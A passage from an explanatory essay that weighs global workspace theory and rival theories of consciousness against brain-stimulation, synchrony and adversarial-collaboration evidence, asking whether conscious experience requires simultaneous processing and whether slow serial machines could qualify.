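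Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, call a stimulus "subliminal" if it is too weak for people to detect even when they attend to it, and "preconscious" if they could have seen it but were distracted. In global workspace theory, the parked car is preconscious because the brain is already processing it in detail but the person isn't attending to it.

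Attention can affect perception of a stimulus even after the stimulus has gone. In experiments by Claire Sergent and colleagues, people saw a faint striped pattern for 50 milliseconds, and then a cue drew their attention to where it had been. The cue helped them identify the direction of the stripes and also made the pattern seem more visible. According to Mashour and colleagues, a cue can bring a stimulus into consciousness as late as 900 milliseconds afterward. The brain evidently keeps information that people can bring into consciousness on demand. Someone who thinks people experience more than they can report could say that the cue preserved a fading experience instead of creating one.

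The argument for the simultaneity requirement has as its first premise that a moment of experience contains a lot. The availability account weakens this premise. The person at the window could have access to hundreds of details even if the brain never joins them in one state, just as a person with a library card has access to a million books without reading them all at once.

A supporter of the requirement can object that the street already seems full before the person checks anything, and that this impression is itself an experience. Under the theory, something in the workspace must account for it. A brief summary, such as "a busy street with many cars", might be enough. This explanation has the same weakness as other summary accounts of vision, but if it is right, a small amount of information can produce a strong conviction that there is much more.

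### Access without experience?

Critics say the theory explains how information becomes available for speech, memory and action, but not why any of this feels like something. A company might send every important message to every department, but we don't usually think such a company has experiences. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) similarly objects that broadcasting has more to do with what consciousness does than with what generates it.

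Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache answer that the global availability of information "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". On this view, broadcasting is the experience, just as the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules, so we shouldn't look for a further step that produces it. Dehaene's example is a driver who notices the low-fuel light. The car's electronics also register the low fuel, but only one part of the car uses that information, whereas the driver can talk about it, remember it, worry about it and change the route.

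The example shows that the driver and the car differ, but not that the difference is experience. On one rival view, local processing gives people experiences they can't access. Mashour and colleagues reply that nobody can test this view unless they can produce experience without access. That objection is fair, but it also applies to global workspace theory. If researchers can identify experiences only through some form of access, they can't show that experience never occurs without it.

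Access may also occur without experience. Schwitzgebel suggests that the goal of impressing colleagues could affect everything a speaker does during a talk without the speaker experiencing it from moment to moment. A supporter of the theory could say that the goal influences many processes without entering the workspace, but would then have to explain what entering requires beyond that influence.

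Global workspace theory mostly describes functional binding rather than phenomenal binding. When someone calls your name, it explains how the name, the direction it came from and the speaker's voice come to guide your behavior together. It also identifies a shared physical basis for these contents, because the neurons that carry them affect one another in the same ignited network. But it has no answer of its own to Gómez-Emilsson's objection that interacting parts never become one thing.

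### Could a workspace run slowly?

Conscious broadcasting is often called serial, meaning that one content follows another in the workspace. This doesn't imply that the brain produces each content one step at a time, so it doesn't favor machines that work that way. Millions of neurons in a human brain may be active together while they carry a single content, though that doesn't show that they have to be.

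Dehaene and Naccache say that workspace neurons can make information available when they are active "for a minimal duration", according to *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates*. There is some evidence of such a minimum in human vision. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, say that people fail to see a flashed image if a masking pattern follows it within about 50 milliseconds. In some models, this is the time the brain needs to set up lasting activity in its feedback loops, so a machine with slower loops would need longer.

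These figures are minimums, so they don't rule out slow systems. Dehaene also describes a recent experiment on babies three and a half months old. A teddy bear held their attention, and then a face appeared to one side. When the babies didn't move their eyes, their pupils reacted to the face only if it came 1.2 seconds after the bear, not 0.4 or 0.8. Adults recover from the attentional blink in about half a second. If babies have the same kind of workspace, it apparently takes them much longer to clear it.

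*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) defines ignition as a sudden change from processing with local effects to processing with effects across the system, which happens once a signal passes a threshold. This definition sets no fixed timing and doesn't require a late brain response, a particular frequency of brain waves or a particular place in the brain.

The theory also has versions for computers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes the Conscious Turing Machine, for which Blum and Blum wrote explicit rules for competition, storage and broadcast. A serial computer could follow rules like these. Suppose eight processes each submit a piece of content with a score for its importance. The computer compares the first two scores, keeps the content with the higher one, compares that with the third, and so on. After seven comparisons it has a winner, which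 it copies to each of the eight processes in turn. These 15 operations happen one at a time, but at the end every process has the same content.

The computer would have to keep the winning content in place until the last process had received it, and stop the other processes from acting on old information in the meantime. Those conditions concern order and storage, not speed, so the broadcast would still succeed after 15 days if each operation took a day.

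Someone can accept the theory without calling such a machine conscious. *On the utility of toy models* distinguishes a cautious reading, limited to the claim that global broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, from an ambitious one that treats competition and broadcasting as evidence of consciousness more generally. The cautious reading has no implications for whether slow computers are conscious. Dehaene is closer to the ambitious reading, since he calls consciousness a computational property that engineers could build into machines. A supporter of Chord could accept his account of human brains and add that the ingredients must be active together, a condition the theory neither requires nor refutes.

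### Three rivals

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places consciousness at an earlier stage than the workspace. Visual areas that respond to color and shape send signals back and forth, and these local loops can be enough for experience, even if the information never reaches the processes that control speech. This allows for a much richer experience than the workspace does. Signals take time to go around a loop, so experience doesn't depend on a single instant, and no single loop has to connect everything a person experiences.

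According to higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind represents it in the right way. For example, Hakwan Lau thinks a sensory signal becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism classifies it as more than noise and makes it available for reasoning. The signal needn't reach the whole brain. The monitoring could happen after the signal, and in Richard Brown's version the represented state doesn't have to exist. These theories also have trouble excluding very simple systems, because a computer that reads its own memory arguably represents its own states.

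Dennett's Multiple Drafts model is close to global workspace theory but has no single workspace. He compares consciousness to fame in the brain, and a content has more or less of it depending on how many processes it influences. Some visual illusions seem to fit this. People say that one of two equal objects looks smaller, but they open their fingers to the same width when reaching for each, so the illusion affects what they say but not their grip. Fame also builds up over time, which fits Dennett and Kinsbourne's doubt that there is an exact moment when a content becomes conscious.

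The table compares these theories with the others that bear on the requirement.

| Theory | Amount | Integration | Simultaneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No minimum; usually a few items | One content available to many processes | Content must last until they receive it; no fixed time |
| Recurrent processing | No minimum; experience may be rich | Feedback loops, which can be local | Enough time for signals to return |
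| Higher-order | No minimum | A state and a representation of it | Not required |
| Multiple Drafts | No minimum | Influence on many processes, in degrees | Not required; there may be no exact moment |
| Integrated information | No stated minimum; a great deal in ordinary experience | Any cut would destroy some of the whole's causal power | Within one time step, perhaps 100 milliseconds in a brain |
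| Electromagnetic field (McFadden) | No stated minimum | The field combines the influence of many neurons | Information present together in the field, though changes take time to spread |
| Field pockets (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy) | Can be very little | One closed region of a field | The region can extend over time |
| Orch OR (Wiest) | No stated minimum | An entangled quantum state | One collapse |
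| Organizational invariance (Chalmers) | No general minimum | The same detailed pattern of cause and effect | Not required if the pattern survives |
| Chord (Bennett) | However many ingredients the experience has | Not part of Chord itself | All ingredients present together at some step |

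## Do brain measurements support the requirement?

The brain studies that led Bennett to favor Chord support part of the simultaneity requirement. When people are conscious, activity in one part of the brain affects distant parts in complex ways, and this largely stops in dreamless sleep and under several anesthetics. But these effects take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so they are evidence that consciousness needs integration, not that everything has to happen at one instant. In some respects, activity across the brain is more simultaneous when people are unconscious.

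### A pulse to the brain, awake and asleep

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about as often in deep sleep as in quiet wakefulness, as Tononi and Massimini explain in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?* (2008). In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Massimini, Tononi and their colleagues tested whether parts of the cortex stop affecting one another during sleep. They used a magnetic coil to send a brief pulse through the scalp into the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the response while people lay awake with their eyes closed, and again after they fell asleep.

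| | Awake | Deep sleep |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Begins about 15 milliseconds after the pulse | About twice as large |
| Spread | Reaches connected areas several centimeters away, including some in the other hemisphere | Stays near the site of the pulse |
| Duration | About 300 milliseconds | Less than 150 milliseconds |

Tononi and Massimini think the response dies out because neurons in deep sleep can't stay active for long. These neurons briefly stop firing after a second or so of activity, and extra activity makes them stop sooner. A pulse therefore causes neurons near it to stop firing, which keeps the response from spreading.

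A stronger pulse to a well-connected area farther back did spread across the sleeping brain, but it had much the same effect everywhere, and neurons over a large region fell silent together. The waking response was a series of waves that reached different places at different times. If simultaneous activity mattered most, we might expect the waking response to be the more simultaneous of the two.

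The experiment is better evidence of integration than a recording of ordinary brain activity would be. In such a recording, activity in two areas can rise and fall together just because a third area drives both. When researchers cause the activity themselves, they can see whether one area affects another.

### Putting a number on the response

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned this method into a single number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers calculate it as follows:

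1. They give a magnetic pulse and record the brain's electrical response for about 300 milliseconds.
2. They estimate which places in the cortex produced the response.
3. They draw up a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enter a 1 wherever the pulse had a statistically significant effect and a 0 everywhere else.
4. They compress the grid with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the kind of method that makes zip files smaller, and count the distinct patterns it finds.
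5. They compare this count with the count for a random grid that has the same proportion of 1s.

In symbols,

PCI = c log<sub>2</sub> L / (L × H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of cells in the grid, and H is the number of bits per cell in the random grid. A response that stays in one place leaves most of the grid filled with 0s, so it compresses well and scores low. A response that is the same everywhere also scores low, because its rows repeat. To score high, a response has to be both widespread and varied.

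Casali and colleagues tested the index on patients with severe brain injuries, among others. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, scored 0.19–0.31, while patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of it, scored 0.32–0.49.

Researchers can't check the index against reports from patients who never respond, so *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) first tested it on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. The index separated all the conscious cases from all the unconscious ones. People who later reported experiences from dreaming or from being under the anesthetic ketamine scored high, even though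 they had been unresponsive at the time. The researchers then applied the index to patients who couldn't report anything. *Beyond the brain* puts the threshold at about 0.31 and says that unresponsive patients who score above it tend to recover better.

These results are impressive, but they don't favor one theory of consciousness over its main rivals. Barrett and colleagues point out that the results fit weaker versions of integrated information theory, which don't identify consciousness with Φ, equally well. The results arguably also fit global workspace theory, since a brain in which activity can't spread can't broadcast anything.

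The index doesn't measure simultaneity either. Suppose a response involves eight areas and lasts for eight steps. If all the areas switch on and off together, a single yes or no describes each step, so the whole response takes 8 bits to describe. If exactly one area is active at each step, in no particular order, picking out that area takes 3 bits per step, or 24 bits in total. This second response is three times as complex, even though no two areas are ever active together. Many areas of a waking brain are active at the same time, but its high score doesn't come from that simultaneity.

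### Words people see and words they miss

Other studies compare brain activity when people see something with activity when they miss it. In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) showed 15 people a word for 33 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after it. They made the word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the patterns. A second word appeared about half a second later, and the participants said whether the two words were the same. They were right 94.5% of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2% of the time when it was hidden, which is no better than guessing.

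Participants' brains still processed the hidden words. In a separate test, 20 people classified a word about 15 milliseconds faster when the hidden word before it was related in meaning.

Scalp electrodes picked up rhythms of 50–57 cycles per second that were about equally strong for visible and hidden words. But from 80 to 130 milliseconds after a word appeared, the rhythms at distant electrodes were more synchronized if the word was visible. Melloni and colleagues suggest that this brief synchrony lets the word into consciousness, though they leave open whether it is the basis of the experience or only triggers what follows.

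The finding seems to support the simultaneity requirement, but "synchronized" has a technical meaning here. For each trial, the researchers worked out how far one rhythm lagged behind the other and represented the lag as an arrow of length 1, like the hand of a clock. They then averaged the arrows from all N trials:

PLV = | (1/N) × (sum of the N arrows) |

The length of the average arrow is the phase-locking value (PLV). If the lag is the same on every trial, all the arrows point the same way and the PLV is 1. If the lag is random, the arrows mostly cancel out and the PLV is close to 0. For example, a rhythm of 50 cycles per second peaks every 20 milliseconds. Two areas with this rhythm have a PLV of 1 if their peaks always come 5 milliseconds apart, just as they would if they always peaked together.

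Melloni and colleagues found that the lags were not centered on zero. They used this to answer the objection that separate areas can look coordinated when electrical activity from a single source reaches several electrodes through the head, which would produce no lag. The lags are therefore evidence both that distant areas really were coordinated and that they weren't all peaking at the same instant.

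The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and others have found a different timing. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports stronger synchrony at 40–60 cycles per second between 150 and 500 milliseconds after people perceived a stimulus. Koch, Massimini and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of consciousness* (2016), warn that some proposed markers of consciousness have turned out to be illusory.

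Synchrony can also be high when people are unconscious. Tononi and Massimini note that some slower rhythms become more synchronized in deep sleep, and that fast rhythms can be strong under anesthesia. They conclude that synchrony itself isn't what matters for consciousness. Supporters of global workspace theory can accept this, since *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* describes long-distance synchrony as necessary for conscious access but not sufficient.

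### Most of the brain's neurons

About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. It helps people balance and time and correct their movements, which involves processing a great deal of information in parallel. Yet people who lose much of it to a stroke or surgery remain conscious. They may walk unsteadily, slur their speech or have some difficulty with thinking, but they still see, hear and feel pain. Damage to much smaller areas of the cortex can remove an aspect of experience, such as color.

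Tononi attributes the difference to the cerebellum's separate modules, which have little effect on one another. Areas of the cortex are densely connected in both directions. If consciousness depended only on how much a system processes at once, losing the cerebellum should severely impair consciousness.

The cerebellum case supports the integration part of the requirement, but it doesn't show whether consciousness also needs a large amount of information, because the cerebellum has plenty of activity and little integration. To test the amount separately, researchers would need a highly integrated system that processes very little information, and a way to tell whether it was conscious.

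Other theories can explain the cerebellum too. Global workspace theorists can say that its modules don't broadcast their results, and recurrent processing theorists can say that it lacks the right feedback loops. Aaronson's objection still applies, since evidence from these patients can't show that the cerebellum has no experience of its own.

### Two theories in one experiment

Researchers often test their own theories with methods that favor those theories. To avoid this, supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed in advance with neutral researchers on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Only the neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

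The researchers used a scanner to track blood flow in the brains of 120 of the 256 participants, and measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which give the most precise signals but cover only some areas of the brain.

All participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. Participants pressed a button only for certain targets, so most pictures required no response. The researchers then tested three pairs of predictions.

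| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry what people see? | **Passed.** Signals from the back of the brain revealed both the kind of picture and the way it faced. Adding frontal signals didn't help. | **Mixed.** Frontal signals revealed the kind of picture, but hardly anything about the way it faced. |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | **Passed, with a gap.** Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but information about the way a face was turned soon faded. | **Failed.** The frontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but not when it disappeared. |
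| Which areas work together? | **Failed.** Early and later visual areas didn't stay synchronized. | **Mixed.** The planned measure found no link at the predicted time, but an exploratory one did. |

Some of these results depend on only a few electrodes. Activity lasted as long as the picture at 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain. None of the 655 in the frontal cortex showed the predicted response at both the beginning and the end. A further exploratory analysis found one that did, but it responded earlier than the theory predicted.

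Supporters of both theories gave their own interpretations alongside the neutral researchers', and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have published another reading of the data. Supporters of integrated information theory can point out that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, so the recordings could have missed the synchrony. Workspace supporters can argue that people may not have paid attention when a picture disappeared. But Ferrante and colleagues think the missing response is hard to dismiss, because visual areas responded clearly at that moment and the frontal cortex had responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

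The experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, not its central claim. Either side could therefore give up its prediction about a brain area and keep the rest of the theory. Further tests are under way. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the theories in monkeys and mice, which could provide the single-neuron recordings that the human experiment lacked. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes the magnetic and electrical recordings from the human experiment, which are open to other researchers.

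The question most relevant to the simultaneity requirement is what keeps an experience going. Workspace supporters predicted a burst of frontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, with the brain storing the content silently in between. If they are right, a person can keep experiencing a picture for a second or more while the workspace holds the information without actively processing it. Stored states would then help support an experience, as the values in a serial computer's memory might. Without the second burst, this idea lacks the evidence its supporters hoped for.

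Integrated information theory has a related difficulty. Information about which way a face was turned began to fade from the recordings after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen much longer. People presumably went on seeing which way it faced. The electrodes may have missed the relevant activity, or the experience may not need activity that keeps the same form throughout.

### Experience, report or being awake?

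Besides changing consciousness, deep sleep stops people from responding, planning and forming most memories, so a difference between a waking and a sleeping brain could reflect any of these changes. The complexity index partly overcomes this problem, because people who are dreaming or under ketamine can score high without being awake or responsive.

Researchers can also compare people within non-REM sleep, the stage that includes deep sleep, because people woken from it sometimes say they were experiencing something and sometimes say they weren't. In *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep*, Lee, Baird and colleagues (2019) used magnetic pulses to compare the two cases and found differences in how areas of the brain were connected. Everyone was asleep when the pulses came, so wakefulness can't explain those differences.

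It is much harder to separate experience from the ability to report it later. Someone who had a simple experience and forgot it would say on waking that they had experienced nothing, and researchers would count them as unconscious. An experience has to affect memory and speech to be reported, so we should expect reported experiences to occur with widespread brain activity even if local feedback loops are enough for the experience itself. The complexity index might then measure whether a brain can form experiences that the person can report.

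Ferrante and colleagues reduced this problem by including pictures that people didn't have to respond to. In a separate experiment, they used a surprise memory test to confirm that people were conscious of such pictures. But the memory test was also a kind of report, and it could only detect experiences that people remembered.

### How close together in time?

None of these methods can show that all the ingredients of an experience are present at one instant. Blood flow changes over seconds. Melloni and colleagues measured synchrony over stretches of 128 milliseconds. Even the signals that Ferrante and colleagues mainly relied on, recorded by electrodes inside the skull, are too slow. They were rhythms of 70–150 cycles per second, in which one cycle lasts about 7–14 milliseconds. A spike in one neuron lasts about 1 millisecond, so dozens of neurons could fire one after another within 128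 milliseconds, and the recording might look the same as if some of them had fired together.

Better instruments would help, but they wouldn't show whether consciousness requires simultaneous processing. A brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so some of those that contribute to an experience will nearly always be active at the same time, whether or not the experience depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the timing of the neurons' activity and leave everything else the same.

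The participants also all had human brains, in which signals fade within a fraction of a second unless something renews them. Brain areas that need to affect one another therefore have to do so quickly. A computer can store a signal for a year and then use it unchanged. Studies of people can't show whether experience in general requires fast coordination or whether brains need it only because their signals fade.

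### An experiment with two spots of light

Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see small spots of light. Some patients already have electrodes there for medical reasons, and researchers could use these electrodes to test whether the brain activity for two spots has to overlap in time for a person to see both at once. They would find two electrodes that each produce a spot in a different place. They would then stimulate one briefly and then the other, varying the gap from zero to half a second. After each trial, the person would say whether there was a moment when they saw both spots.

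The table shows whether someone could see both spots in one moment under three assumptions, if the spikes at each site last less than 10 milliseconds and the voltage changes they cause in nearby neurons last about 20.

| Gap | Spikes must overlap | Voltage changes must overlap | Both must fall within 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | No | Yes | Yes |
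| 50 milliseconds | No | No | Yes |
| 500 milliseconds | No | No | No |

If people saw both spots together just as often with a gap of 50 milliseconds as with no gap, it would be hard to argue that the activity at the two sites has to overlap. A supporter of Chord could reply that the brain delays the earlier signal and that the two overlap later in another area. To test this possibility, the researchers would also need to record from other areas and decide beforehand which activity counts as an ingredient of the experience. Otherwise, supporters could always say that the overlap happened somewhere without an electrode.

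If the researchers found such an area, they could try to prevent the overlap there by suppressing the response to one spot whenever the response to the other was active. They would have to keep the total activity the same, which is probably beyond current methods in people. If people then stopped saying that they saw both spots, that would be the best evidence so far for strict simultaneity in human brains. The researchers would still have to find out whether they had split the experience or only stopped people from reporting it.
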